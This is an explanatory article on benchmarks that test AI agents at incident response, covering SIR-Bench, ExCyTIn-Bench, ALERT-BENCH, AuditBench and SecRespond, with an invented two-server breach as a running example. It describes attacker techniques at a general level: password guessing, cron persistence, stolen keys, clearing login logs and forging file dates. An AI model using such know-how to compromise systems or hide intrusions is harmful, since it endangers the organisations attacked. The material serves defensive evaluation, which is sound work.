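# Can AI agents respond to a security breach? Tests of detection, clean-up and threat hunting

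## Incident response and the ways of testing an AI agent at it

Incident response is the work an organisation does after someone breaks into its computers: finding out what happened, stopping the attack from spreading, removing whatever the intruder left and restoring services. In larger organisations most of it falls to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches the systems and handles alerts, which are warnings that security products raise when activity matches a rule or looks abnormal. Companies have begun to hand parts of this work to AI agents, programs in which a language model reads evidence, picks the next step and carries it out with software tools. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) cites a 2025 count of more than 50 start-ups in the field.

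In the tests published in 2026, AI agents followed alerts well but were much weaker at finding compromise that no alert had flagged and at finishing a clean-up. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) gave their agent at Amazon Web Services 794 cases that each began with an alert, and it recognised 97.1% of the real attacks among them. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) gave five models raw Windows logs with no hint of where to look, and the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged 3.8% of the malicious events on average. Comparing these percentages exaggerates the difference, because the first counts whole incidents and the second counts single log entries. But *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness when it tested 23 models on one set of machines. The models mostly found what the alerts exposed and often missed intrusions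 that had raised none, and no model both fully detected the compromise of a machine and fully planned its repair. All three tests predate the strongest models of December 2026.

### A small breach

An invented company runs an online shop on two Linux servers. One serves the web pages and the other holds the customer database. An attacker's program tries common passwords against the web server's remote login, and after about 900 attempts one works. The attacker installs a cryptocurrency miner, which uses the server's processor to earn digital money for the attacker. Next, the attacker adds a line to the server's list of scheduled tasks so that the server downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it at three every night. Last, the attacker finds a key file, which serves in place of a password, and uses it to log in to the database server. The shop's own software uses the same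 key every night to copy the day's orders between the servers.

| Trace | Machine | Alert? | If it stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login with the guessed password | Web server | Yes, for the many failures before it | The attacker can log in again |
| Miner | Web server | Yes, for the processor load and the connection to a known mining service | The mining goes on |
| Scheduled task | Web server | No | The attacker's script runs every night |
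| Login with the stolen key | Database server | No, because the shop uses the same key from the same machine | The customer data stays exposed |

If the staff deal only with the two alerts, they stop the miner, delete it and change the password, and the alerts end. At three the next morning the scheduled task runs, since it needs no password, and the miner is back. The script can also do anything else the attacker puts in it, such as opening a new connection into the server. From there the attacker can still open the database with the stolen key.

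A scheduled task of this sort is a persistence mechanism, a change that lets an attacker return after a reboot or a partial clean-up. It raises no alert partly because administrators routinely use cron, the Linux utility for scheduling tasks, to run backups and updates. MITRE's *Cross-Platform Detection of Cron Job Abuse for Persistence and Execution* (2025) describes how a defender could catch the abuse by looking for a change to the schedule by an unexpected user or program, followed by an uncommon program running at regular intervals. This requires a log of file changes, a log of every program started, and a decision about which users may schedule tasks. The invented company keeps neither log, and its ordinary records show only that one more nightly job ran.

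MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques from the American non-profit MITRE, gives researchers a shared vocabulary for breaches like this one. It groups techniques by purpose into tactics, such as getting in, staying in and moving around. It has entries for password guessing, mining on someone else's machine and logging in over a remote connection, and MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2019) covers cron under the number T1053.003. The current version is the twentieth, from October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Test designers use the technique numbers to show how broad a test is. Matching an event to a number doesn't show that it is an attack, though, because the shop's backup job and the attacker's job both use cron.

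### The stages of the response

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a guide to incident response. Its 2012 edition showed the work as a cycle of phases, which a separate team could usually complete in a day or two. The current revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), drops the cycle because recovery now often takes weeks or months. It divides the handling of an incident into detecting, responding and recovering, and treats preparation as ongoing work.

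Triage is an early step in which someone verifies that an incident has really occurred and estimates how severe and urgent it is. At the shop, an analyst sees the two alerts, checks that nobody on the staff installed the mining program, and concludes that the attack is real. Investigation then establishes the sequence of events, the machines involved and the root cause. The analyst reads the login records, finds the 900 attempts and the one that worked, and learns how the attacker got in.

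Threat hunting is the search for intrusions that have not triggered an alert. *Unsupervised Threat Hunting using Continuous Bag-of-Terms-and-Time (CBoTT)* (2024) says it often needs a human-centred approach, in which hunters who know how their organisation normally uses its technology look for harmful departures from that. At the shop, a hunter would go through every scheduled task and find out who put it there. The hunter would also compare the key logins on the database server with the time of the nightly copy, and notice one in the middle of the afternoon. Once an incident is known, Nelson and colleagues recommend a search of this kind on both the machines the attacker is known to have targeted and other likely targets. They warn that if responders skip this search or do it superficially, the incident may continue elsewhere indefinitely without anyone knowing.

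Containment means stopping the attack from spreading, for example by isolating the web server or disabling the account with the guessed password. Isolating the web server takes the shop offline, but waiting is also risky because the attacker has already reached the database by spreading from one machine to others in the network, which is called lateral movement. Nelson and colleagues treat the choice as a trade-off between a quick recovery and a more thorough investigation, and give no fixed rule for it.

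In the guide, eradication means removing persistence mechanisms and entry points. Remediation, the more common term in tests of agents, includes eradication and a check that the service works again afterwards. For the shop, this means deleting the miner and the scheduled task, changing the password, replacing the key on both servers and searching the database server for anything else the attacker did there. Recovery means returning the systems to normal operation by restoring clean backups or rebuilding them.

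Rebuilding without a hunt sometimes works, because wiping the web server removes the scheduled task whether or not anyone has found it. But restoring a backup from the day after the break-in would bring the task back, which is why Nelson and colleagues want responders to check backups for signs of compromise before using them. Wiping the web server also does nothing about the stolen key or the machine it gave access to.

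### What an agent works with

An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools and a working loop. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) describes a loop for incident analysis. The model reviews the available information and plans a step, and the harness runs that step in an isolated command-line session. The model then summarises the output and adds the summary to a running history before planning again.

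What a model can find depends on its tools. An agent at the shop with only a log-search tool would see that a nightly job ran, but could not open the schedule file to read what the job does. Permissions matter too, since some agents may only read and report, while others may disable accounts or cut off machines. A score therefore reflects the model, harness and tools together. Wang and colleagues ran all their models in the same harness, OpenCode, with the same instructions and tools, so that differences between scores would come from the models.

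The evidence is mostly alerts and telemetry (the records that machines and services keep of what happens on them). Cai, DeStefano and colleagues argue in *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) that a realistic test should keep the flaws in this evidence. Real alerts arrive late, some are false, and some attacks trigger no alerts.

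### Counting what an agent finds

Suppose the agent at the shop examines fourteen items. Four are the malicious traces in the table, and ten are harmless, including the real backup job. The agent reports three items as malicious: the guessed-password login, the miner and the real backup job.

Recall is the share of the malicious items that the agent found, here two of four, or 50%. Precision is the share of its reports that were correct, two of three, or 67%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly reported, one of ten, or 10%.

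None of these measures is enough alone. An agent that reported all fourteen items would have perfect recall but a false-positive rate of 100%, while one that reported only the miner would have perfect precision but a recall of 25%. Begimher and colleagues therefore publish both the share of real attacks that the agent recognises and the share of false alarms that it correctly dismisses.

Harmless items usually far outnumber malicious ones, so an agent with a low false-positive rate can still raise many false alarms. Suppose the two servers write 100,000 log entries in the week of the breach, and 1,000 of them come from the attack. An agent that catches all 1,000 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises 990 false alarms, which gives it a precision of about 50%.

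Recall also depends on whether the researchers count log entries or traces. If 900 of those 1,000 entries are the password attempts, an agent that finds only the password attack has a recall of 90% by log entry and 25% by trace. Papers also define terms differently. Barnes uses "false positive rate" for the share of whole exercises in which the agent took at least one wrong containment action, so an agent that isolates the right server and one wrong one has failed the exercise.

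### Four kinds of test

In many tests of investigation, researchers stage or re-enact an attack, keep the alerts or logs, and let the agent search them afterwards. Begimher and colleagues re-enact patterns from real incidents in cloud environments that they control. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) draws on 57 tables of data from the cloud account of Alpine Ski House, a fictional company used for product demonstrations. The researchers know what the attacker did, so they can mark each answer against the facts. They can also give a later model the same evidence. Such a test shows whether an agent can connect scattered records into an account of the attack, but not whether it would find something that nobody recorded, such as the contents of the shop's schedule file. It also shows little about containment, because the agent's conclusions have no effect on the attacker or the shop.

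Researchers can get around the gap in the records by copying the whole disk of a compromised machine and having the agent read the copy. The schedule file, the key and the miner are all on it, whether or not they appeared in an alert, which makes this a good test of the search for persistence mechanisms. However, the copy has no running programs or open connections, and the attacker is gone. Wang and colleagues have the agent write a remediation plan, then use language models as judges to score it against a checklist. A judge can detect that the plan leaves out the stolen key, but is less able to detect that a command in the plan would stop the shop from taking orders.

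Each of the ten disks in SecRespond represents a single machine, but Wang and colleagues call each one a "cyber range". The term can mislead because it means a purpose-built environment for practising or testing attack and defence, which many readers will picture as a network. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) uses it for networks, some with more than 20 machines. With only the web server's disk, an agent might find the key and signs that someone had used it, but it could not examine the database server, so its score would not show whether it could have cleaned up both.

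Other researchers simulate the response as a sequence of decisions. In OpenSec, the agent reads logs, alerts and emails, and can isolate a machine, block an internet domain or reset a user's account, while a scripted attacker moves from a phishing email towards stealing data. In *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026), the agent predicts the outcomes of several possible actions before choosing one. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) finds a substantial group of automated defence agents in CAGE-type environments, which are simulated networks that come from reinforcement learning (training programs by reward).

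Simulations are good for studying timing and restraint, such as whether an agent cuts off the database server before it has any evidence that the server is compromised, or waits until the data has gone. They are much less useful for studying the practical work. In a simulation, an agent isolates a machine by picking "isolate machine" from a list, but at the shop it would have to find a command that works without locking itself out. Barnes notes that OpenSec runs no real exploits or malware. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues object that what agents learn from such abstract lists of actions does not carry over to real infrastructure.

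In a test on a live network, the agent's commands take effect on running machines while an attacker is at work. In the trials by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, language models control both sides. A wrong command can break a service, and an overlooked key can let the attacker take over another machine. This kind of test is the closest to a real incident, but it is harder to repeat because both sides behave differently from one run to the next, and a weak attacker makes any defender look good. A defender that starts before the break-in can also fix the weaknesses the attacker would have used. If the shop's agent had switched off password logins a day earlier, the attacker's 900 guesses would have failed, and the test could not have shown whether the agent could find a hidden task or a stolen key.

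## Checking alerts and following leads in SIR-Bench and ExCyTIn-Bench

An agent's most guided job after a break-in starts with an alert. The agent triages the alert, then follows it to the other accounts, machines and files that the attacker touched. An agent can appear to do this without investigating. At the shop, it could report that the web server is probably running a miner because the server has connected to a known mining service, but that report would only repeat the alert. Begimher and colleagues call this "alert parroting" and designed SIR-Bench to distinguish it from investigation.

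### How SIR-Bench replays an incident

SIR-Bench starts with 129 incident patterns from the records of Amazon's own security responders, with anything that could identify a customer removed. For each pattern, software builds a small cloud environment similar to the original, with servers, storage and user roles, then carries out the attack from a machine in a separate account. In a typical case, the attacker uses leaked access keys, takes on roles in other accounts, lists the stored files and copies them out. Because the actions really happen, Amazon's logging service, CloudTrail, records them as it would for a customer. The software links each action to its log entries to produce a first list of what an investigation should find. Security engineers then add findings that require some inference and delete any that the logs could not support.

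A language model created variations of the 129 patterns by changing names, regions, times and some of the attacker's techniques. Engineers reviewed the variations and rejected about 15%, leaving 794 cases. Of these, 475 are real attacks and 319 are false alarms, such as an administrator's legitimate work that resembles an attack, or a storage folder that its owner made public on purpose. There are about six cases per pattern, so many are similar and the set is less varied than its size suggests.

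Begimher and colleagues measure how accurately the agent triages both real attacks and false alarms, how many novel findings it makes, and whether it uses the tools that the type of investigation calls for. A novel finding is a fact that was not in the alert, that bears on whether an attack took place, and that the agent could only have learned by querying a tool.

A model judge then checks whether the evidence supports the agent's verdict. It is told to assume that no security activity took place and to give credit only for concrete evidence to the contrary. The researchers count findings separately, using word overlap. A finding counts if enough of its words appear in the same order in the agent's report. They also tried using a model to match findings, but dropped it because human reviewers often disagreed with its matches. Word overlap agreed with human reviewers 91.3% of the time, but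 it is crude and would count "The attacker never copied the customer files" as a match for "the attacker copied the customer files".

Amazon's agent identified 97.1% of the real attacks, missing 14 of 475, and dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms. It made an average of 5.67 novel findings per case, so it did more than repeat the alerts. It also used every expected tool in every case, and the researchers made that measure optional because it no longer distinguishes between strong agents.

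The agent's result for coverage was weaker. It found 41.9% of the novel findings that the engineers had listed for the real attacks. Coverage was lowest, at 18.0%, when the attacker ran a malicious file on a server. CloudTrail records requests to Amazon's cloud services but not activity inside a server, such as a scheduled task like the one at the shop, so the agent had little to search.

Even the 41.9% coverage figure may be too high, because it equals the coverage for the best of the four attack types, and the other three are well below it. Weighting the types by their number of cases gives about 34%. The same calculation reproduces the reported detection rate of 97.1%, but its result for rejecting false alarms, 69%, does not match the reported figure.

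Amazon built the agent, the cases and the scoring, and Begimher and colleagues give no results for any other agent, so it is unclear whether 97.1% reflects a strong agent or easy cases. They compare the agent with human analysts, who typically recognise 85–90% of real attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms, but those figures come from operational records rather than the same cases.

### When most alerts are false

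In SIR-Bench, 60% of the alerts are real, so most of what the agent escalates to a human is worth reading. It escalated 461 real attacks and 85 false alarms, a precision of 84%. Suppose instead that a security operations centre receives 10,000 alerts and only 100 of them are real. At the same two rates, the agent would sort them like this:

| | Real attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 97 | about 2,630 |
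| Dismissed | 3 | about 7,270 |

Under 4% of the escalated alerts are now real. The agent has still removed almost three quarters of the queue while missing three attacks, which is useful if people check the rest. Those 2,630 mistakes would be much more harmful if the agent could cut off a machine whenever it judged an alert to be real, a problem that Barnes's OpenSec tests directly.

How realistic the example is depends on which stage of the process the agent handles. Begimher and colleagues say that their share of false alarms, 40%, is close to what they see in production. But *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage of triage with tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises. An agent that receives only the alerts passed by earlier filters would do much better than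 one that reads everything. The base rate is also a reason to distrust a single combined score. Begimher and colleagues report a score of 0.942, which would be the same whether 60% or 1% of alerts were real. They give detection nine times the weight of rejection because, they say, a missed attack lets the intruder stay.

### How ExCyTIn-Bench builds a question

*ExCyTIn-Bench*, built by a team mostly from Microsoft, focuses on how well an agent follows a lead from one record to the next, which SIR-Bench does not settle. The agent gets a clue and a question, and must find the answer by querying 57 tables of logs from a fictional company, Alpine Ski House. The logs cover eight staged attacks, including a ransomware campaign and the takeover of business email accounts. The shortest attack lasted 11 minutes and the longest more than five days. The database for a single attack averages about 365,000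 rows. The agent gets no description of the tables, so it must work out what each one holds.

The questions come from a graph. Every alert in the logs lists the things it concerns, such as an account, a machine, an internet address or a file, which the researchers call entities. The graph has one node for each alert and one for each entity, and a line connects every alert to each of its entities. Two alerts that list the same account are therefore linked through that account. An analyst's investigation is roughly a walk across this graph, from an alert to an account, then to another alert, and so on.

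To make a question, the researchers pick a starting alert and an ending alert. They use up to two entities from the starting alert as the clue, choosing those farthest from the ending alert. The answer is one entity from the ending alert. A language model turns these into a question and is told not to reveal the answer. The shortest path between the two alerts is the reference solution. The method produced 7,542 questions, of which the researchers used 589 for testing.

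At the shop, the graph would have two alerts, one for the failed logins and one for the miner, joined by the web server that appears in both. A question might describe the failed logins and require the agent to find the address of the mining service. But no question could be about the scheduled task or the stolen key, because no alert mentions them and so they aren't on the graph. An agent's score therefore doesn't directly measure how well it finds traces that no alert flagged.

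An agent that submits the right answer earns 1 point. If the answer is wrong, the grader checks whether it contains any of the intermediate steps in the model solution. The step just before the answer earns 0.4 points, the one before that earns 0.16, and each earlier step earns 0.4 times as much as the one after it. An agent that found the right user but not the right account number would still get partial credit. An average reward of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that the agent answered 60% of the questions correctly.

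### One question, hop by hop

One of the published questions starts with a sign-in from an anonymous internet address at 11:01:27 on 17 July 2024, which could mean that someone was hiding where they were. The question also mentions a suspicious inbox rule. Such rules move or delete mail automatically, and attackers use them to hide messages from an account's owner. The agent has to give the security identifier, or SID, of the account involved, which is the long number that Windows uses to identify it. GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, took 16 steps:

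1. It listed the tables and chose the one for sign-ins. Its first query failed because it had guessed the wrong name for the time column, so it looked the name up.
2. It searched for the address at that exact second and found nothing. It widened the search to the whole day and found the sign-in, which gave it the user's ID.
3. It looked for that user in two tables of email records, and the second gave it the ID of a message.
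4. It searched the table of alert evidence for that message and found an alert. A further query showed that the alert was about a click on a potentially malicious link.
5. It went back to the alert evidence, found one SID repeated there, and submitted it.

GPT-4o's answer was correct, but it never looked at the inbox rule. It assumed that the person who signed in was the person with the rule, and the alert it relied on was about something else. The reference solution needs only two hops, from the sign-in to the user ID and from the user ID to the SID, but the researchers accept any route. An agent can therefore get full credit for reaching the right account without having good grounds for choosing it.

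### Scores, and what happens without the alerts

Claude Opus 4.5 has the highest average reward, 0.606, in the version of *ExCyTIn-Bench* presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. GPT-5.1 is second with 0.582. Both models came out in November 2025, and progress was quick, since o4-mini, released that April, scored 0.368. The paper has no scores for newer models, so the strongest models of December 2026 could be well ahead. *CT0* (2026), a report on a cybersecurity model, describes a later run on 84 of the questions, but its results are not comparable with the 0.606 because it allows only six queries per question and grades by exact match.

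Scores depend partly on how the researchers set up the agent. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.26 to 0.56 when it had worked examples to follow and up to three attempts at each question. But it got another attempt only when the grader had marked the last one wrong, and a real analyst wouldn't get that feedback.

The database included the alert tables in all these runs, and the answer to the worked question came directly from one of them. To imitate an attack that security products had missed, the researchers removed the alert tables and ran GPT-4o again. Its reward fell from 0.260 to 0.213. When they left only the alerts, it rose to 0.459. The ordinary logs, where unflagged traces would be, mostly made GPT-4o perform worse.

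The fall to 0.213 probably understates how hard it is to investigate an attack that triggers no alerts, because the question still includes a clue from an alert and the answer is still something an alert recorded. Chona and colleagues also remove the starting clue in their threat-hunting test, which a later section covers.

### Why agents dismiss real attacks

An agent triaging alerts doesn't know in advance that something suspicious happened, as it does when answering a question in *ExCyTIn-Bench*. Tsegai and colleagues built a benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, to study how agents go wrong in triage. They replayed four days of recorded logs from a company network through Wazuh, a system that collects logs and raises alerts. They gave each agent 1,247 of the resulting alerts, one at a time, of which 225 came from an attack. The agent could search the surrounding records and then had to escalate the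 alert or dismiss it.

All the agents used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, but they worked in five ways. The simplest ran up to three searches and gave a verdict. Another used each result to choose its next search, and a third did this three times and took a majority vote. The last two reviewed their own verdicts, one by criticising its reasoning and the other by writing questions to check them. The simplest agent did best, but it still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The agent that wrote checking questions used more than six times as much text per alert and dismissed 70.2%.

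The researchers went through the records of all 6,235 investigations and found three patterns behind the misses.

Agents took an empty search as a sign that nothing had happened. The step-by-step agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing. In the worked question above, GPT-4o's first search also returned nothing, but it widened the search because the question made clear that the sign-in had taken place. Dismissals after empty searches account for 211 of the 602 misses, about a third. In the rest, the agent had found some records and dismissed the alert anyway.

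Self-review made the agents' verdicts less accurate overall. The self-critical agent corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and the agent with the checking questions corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong. The self-critical agent usually changed its verdicts without looking at new evidence.

In four of the five designs, the agents also gathered less evidence before dismissing an alert than before escalating it. The step-by-step agent averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. Dismissals ought to rest on more evidence, because a person will review an escalated alert but may never look at a dismissed one.

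### AIDA's answer to these failures

Tsegai and colleagues then designed an agent, AIDA, to avoid all three. It splits the work between three language-model roles and a plain program that runs the searches. The Strategist chooses what to search for and commits to a verdict. The Adversary sees the evidence and the verdict, but not the reasoning behind it, and looks for contradictions or gaps. The Judge then decides or asks for another round. The Judge's instructions allow it to dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence of an innocent explanation, or if the search has been thorough enough to justify closing the case.

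In one case, an employee's account logged in to the mail server seven times in three minutes. The Strategist classified this as an attack with 95% confidence, on the grounds that it was too fast for a person. The Adversary pointed out that there were no failed logins or connections from outside the company, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

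AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, and only 12 of those were false alarms. At the same error rates, in a queue of 10,000 alerts with 100 real attacks, it would escalate about 97 attacks and 116 false alarms, so almost half of its escalations would be real. It costs about 11 cents and takes 13 seconds per alert.

Most of this large improvement seems to come from how the Strategist searches, rather than from the argument between the roles. AIDA never reached a final decision on an attack alert without some records to go on, whereas the other agents often did. When the researchers ran the Strategist alone on a subset of 300 alerts, it caught 92.6% of attacks, the same share as the full system. Adding the Adversary and the Judge raised precision from 91% to 98%. In the main test, all 31 verdicts that the Judge overturned were false alarms, so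 it never corrected a missed attack. The researchers had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days.

A bigger problem is that the test contains almost no harmless alerts that closely resemble the attacks, and telling those apart is the hard part of triage. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless alerts in the sample. A filter that escalated everything from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA, although nobody could have known to set it up in advance. Nearly all the attack alerts also came from scanning, when the attacker was still looking for a way in. Only two came from a later step, in which the attacker gained administrator rights, and AIDA missed one of them.

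The results on a second attack, which included password cracking and data theft, are somewhat reassuring. Only 6% of the 337 alerts were real, and AIDA caught 19 of those 20 while raising two false alarms. It missed the other one after searching for a web address that appeared only once, finding only the original alert, and treating that as enough to dismiss it.

### Too much suspicion in audit logs

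Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, found mostly the opposite mistake in the models they tested. Their benchmark, AuditBench, uses audit logs, in which an operating system records what each program does, including the files it opens and the connections it makes. CloudTrail lacks this kind of record. AuditBench has 51 scenarios, 15 of them entirely harmless. The researchers staged about half of the 51 and took the rest from a large public collection from DARPA, the American defence research agency.

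The models had four tasks: deciding whether an alert was real, and finding persistence mechanisms, lateral movement and data theft. They had no tools and could not search. They judged each log in separate pieces, usually of 400 lines. The table adds up the results from both sources for the two largest of the five models.

| Task | Malicious items | GPT-5: found | GPT-5: false alarms | Gemini 2.5 Pro: found | Gemini 2.5 Pro: false alarms |
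|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the alert real? | 10 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 134 |
| Persistence | 9 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 42 |
| Lateral movement | 24 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 45 |
| Data theft | 7 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 37 |

The first row shows false alarms, which are harmless pieces of log that the model called malicious. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged four fifths of the 166 harmless pieces. GPT-5 flagged far fewer but missed almost all the lateral movement and four of the nine persistence mechanisms. The numbers are small, especially for data theft, but no model did well at everything. The smaller models often matched the larger ones.

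Names were the most common source of error. Anand and colleagues read the explanations for the 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models had raised, and in 18 of them the models relied heavily on what a file, program or task was called. Gemini 2.5 Pro described a scheduled task called "clear_logs" as the most damning evidence, and GPT-5 found the same task suspicious because it ran a file called "DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat". The task was part of the machine's normal operation. In 17 of the 19, the models also treated the order of events, such as one program starting another, as a sign of an attack. At the shop, a model that relies on names in this way might flag the backup job if it had an odd name and miss the attacker's task if it had an ordinary one.

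Four of the 19 are debatable. They involved activity, such as turning off a system integrity check, that some security teams would want to hear about. The researchers counted it as harmless because DARPA had. Better instructions raised GPT-5 mini's score for persistence from 0.12 to 0.58, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The new instructions described typical attacker behaviour in more detail and listed common harmless causes.

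Models dismissed too much in ALERT-BENCH and flagged too much in AuditBench. The studies used different models and logs, so their results are not directly comparable, but the way each study supplied the evidence probably matters. In ALERT-BENCH, an agent that searched badly found no evidence of an attack and concluded that there had not been one. In AuditBench, the model received hundreds of log lines with a request to find attacks in them, and some of them usually looked suspicious.

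### Do these tests resemble the job?

*LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, from SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, argues that tests like these miss what matters to defenders. It reviews four benchmarks, including an early version of *ExCyTIn-Bench*, and criticizes them for treating security as a series of isolated questions. Real teams work through queues of related alerts, with incomplete records and under time pressure, and have to decide what to ask. It also objects that language models do the grading, and that the logs come from one tidy, fictional company with eight well-known attacks.

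Both sides have products to sell. SentinelOne competes with Microsoft in security software, and Microsoft uses the benchmark to evaluate its own assistant, Security Copilot, according to Laura French of SC World. Microsoft (2025) says the benchmark improves on tests of static knowledge because the agent has to investigate an attack in several steps. That claim is fair, and SentinelLABS acknowledges that, of the four benchmarks, this one comes closest to real work.

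Some of the criticism is out of date. SentinelLABS cites a best reward of 0.368 as evidence that models struggle to plan an investigation across many tables, but the best is now 0.606. The complaint about grading is also weak in this case. The answers are short, and the researchers checked 163 of the judge's decisions by hand and agreed with all of them. The judge was an OpenAI model, yet an Anthropic model came first. ALERT-BENCH doesn't need a model judge, because each alert has a hidden label.

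An agent that names two accounts gets full credit if one of them is right, because the security experts the researchers consulted thought that narrowing the search to two would still help an analyst. This leniency would matter in practice if the agent were about to disable both accounts, because narrowing the search to two would then help much less.

The point about tidy surroundings is better supported. Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge that some alerts are impossible to settle without knowing an employee's role or whether someone had approved maintenance that day, and their agents could look up neither. None of these tests measures how long an attacker stays in the network before the defenders act. *DiagChain* (2026), a later benchmark on reconstructing attacks, reviews the newer tests and concludes that they still mainly score answers, flags and reports.

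SentinelLABS's most persuasive point is that someone has always asked the right question before the agent starts. In SIR-Bench and ALERT-BENCH, an alert supplies the question, and in *ExCyTIn-Bench*, the question about the inbox rule tells the agent that there is a rule to find. Anand and colleagues reveal less, since their models have to look for any persistence mechanism without knowing whether there is one. But the researchers chose the stretch of log for them, and it was often only 20 seconds long.

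## How SecRespond tests an agent on a compromised machine

SecRespond gives an agent much less guidance than the tests of alert handling do. Wang and colleagues, of Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, published it in July 2026. They attack a cloud server, copy its disk, and ask the agent what happened, what else is wrong with the machine and how to repair it. They tell the agent that the machine is compromised and give it a few alerts to start from, but don't tell it how many traces there are or where to look.

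### What the agent gets and what it writes

The agent works on a separate machine and can read the disk copy with ordinary command-line tools but cannot change it. It also gets up to three files of output from a security product that was monitoring the server. One contains alerts about suspicious programs, connections and logins, and another lists known vulnerabilities in the installed software. The third contains the results of baseline checks, which compare the server's settings with recommended ones and flag problems such as a weak password.

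These files often contain little information. In eight of the ten cases, the vulnerability scan found nothing, and four of those eight have no baseline findings either. In two cases, the empty scan is misleading because the attacker got in through a software flaw that the scanner missed.

The agent keeps a progress file and writes four reports. The intrusion report reconstructs the attack, from the initial entry to the damage. The vulnerability report confirms which software flaws are present, and the baseline report covers unsafe settings. The remediation plan lists repairs in order of priority, with commands where they help. Wang and colleagues tell the agent not to invent vulnerabilities, to say how confident it is when unsure, and to recommend quarantining malicious files rather than deleting them, to preserve evidence.

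The instructions for the two Windows machines also warn that another agent will carry out the plan, so including a command amounts to permission to run it unattended on a working server. The agent being tested must label each repair with its risk, say whether the repair needs human approval, and avoid writing any command that would lock the defenders out. The instructions for the eight Linux machines contain none of this, although a careless command could do just as much harm there.

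### Ten staged attacks

Wang and colleagues chose the scenarios after studying which alerts, vulnerabilities and unsafe settings occurred together on 372 real compromised cloud servers. They then set up and attacked ten machines of their own, rather than using those servers' disks. In four cases, the attacker exploits an unsafe setting, such as a guessable password or a database that requires no password. In four others, the attacker exploits a known software vulnerability. In the last two, the attacker gets into one machine through an unprotected console in Jenkins, a tool for automating software work, and into the other through a malicious software package.

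Building each machine takes 12 stages. The researchers design the scenario, write the attack scripts, choose a victim machine, set it up, check that it is ready and take a clean snapshot. They then set up the attacker's side, run the attack over the network, confirm it worked, collect the security product's output, validate the remediation and take the final snapshot. Human experts check the attack is plausible, review the scripts, make sure enough of the attack raises alerts, and inspect the result.

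Running the attack leaves traces in the machine's logs and settings, including signs of the attacker's attempts to hide. Copying malicious files onto a disk would be easier, but it wouldn't leave these traces. In the SSH-Miner scenario, the attacker clears the login log. In Redis-RCE, the attacker forges the date on the mining program to confuse anyone reconstructing the timeline.

Some file names still show that the breaches were staged. The Windows machine in ASP.NET-ViewState has files called "wmi-fired.log" and "mssql-trigger-fired.log", which name two of the persistence mechanisms that the agent is supposed to discover. Next.js-RCE has one called ".privesc_proof", apparently short for proof of privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights). Few real intruders would choose such revealing names. Anand and colleagues found that models rely heavily on names when they judge what is malicious,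 so files like these could make some traces easier to find than in a real breach.

The range of attacks is also narrow. All eight Linux attacks include cryptocurrency mining, and none of the ten attacks overall encrypts files for ransom. This mix may be typical of compromised cloud servers, but Wang and colleagues give no breakdown of the 372 they studied.

### Most of the attack raises no alert

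SecRespond's central design choice is that the security product detects only part of the attack. On each machine, 30–40% of the attacker's actions can trigger alerts, and the rest leave only changes to files and settings. In the notes published with the data, Wang and colleagues call the alerts "starting points, not complete ground truth". An agent that explained every alert correctly and then stopped would miss more than half of what the attacker did.

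This is the main difference from *ExCyTIn-Bench*, where every answer appears in some alert. SSH-Miner begins much like the breach at the invented shop, with a guessed password, a miner and a scheduled task. Here the scheduled task does raise an alert. The attacker also changes .bashrc, a file of commands that runs when the administrator opens a command-line session, and that change raises no alert.

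The alerts are much more helpful in some cases than in others. Shiro-Fastjson has fifteen, covering most stages of the attack. Redis-RCE has two, both about a single remote-control connection. Neither reveals any of the attacker's four persistence mechanisms: an added login key, a scheduled task, a script that runs at login and another that runs at startup.

The alerts may not be exactly what a security product would have raised. Wang and colleagues say in the paper that they collected them from the security platform after each attack, but in the notes with the data they describe the alerts as synthetic. This may only mean that the alerts come from staged machines.

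### Inside one machine

The server in Next.js-RCE runs a web application built with Next.js, a website framework. The attacker uses a flaw in the framework to run commands with the application's limited rights, and installs a webshell, a small program that accepts commands over the web. The attacker then exploits a badly written helper program to become root, the Linux administrator. As root, the attacker runs a miner, copies the database off the server and installs five persistence mechanisms.

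| What the agent should find | Where it is | Did the security product flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| The vulnerable version of Next.js | The application's package files | No, the vulnerability scan is empty |
| Webshell | Among the application's static files | Yes, by alert |
| Helper program that gives root access | The folder for locally installed programs | Yes, by baseline check |
| Miner | A hidden file in a cache folder | Yes, by alerts on the program and its connection |
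| Scheduled task | Root's cron file | Yes, by alert |
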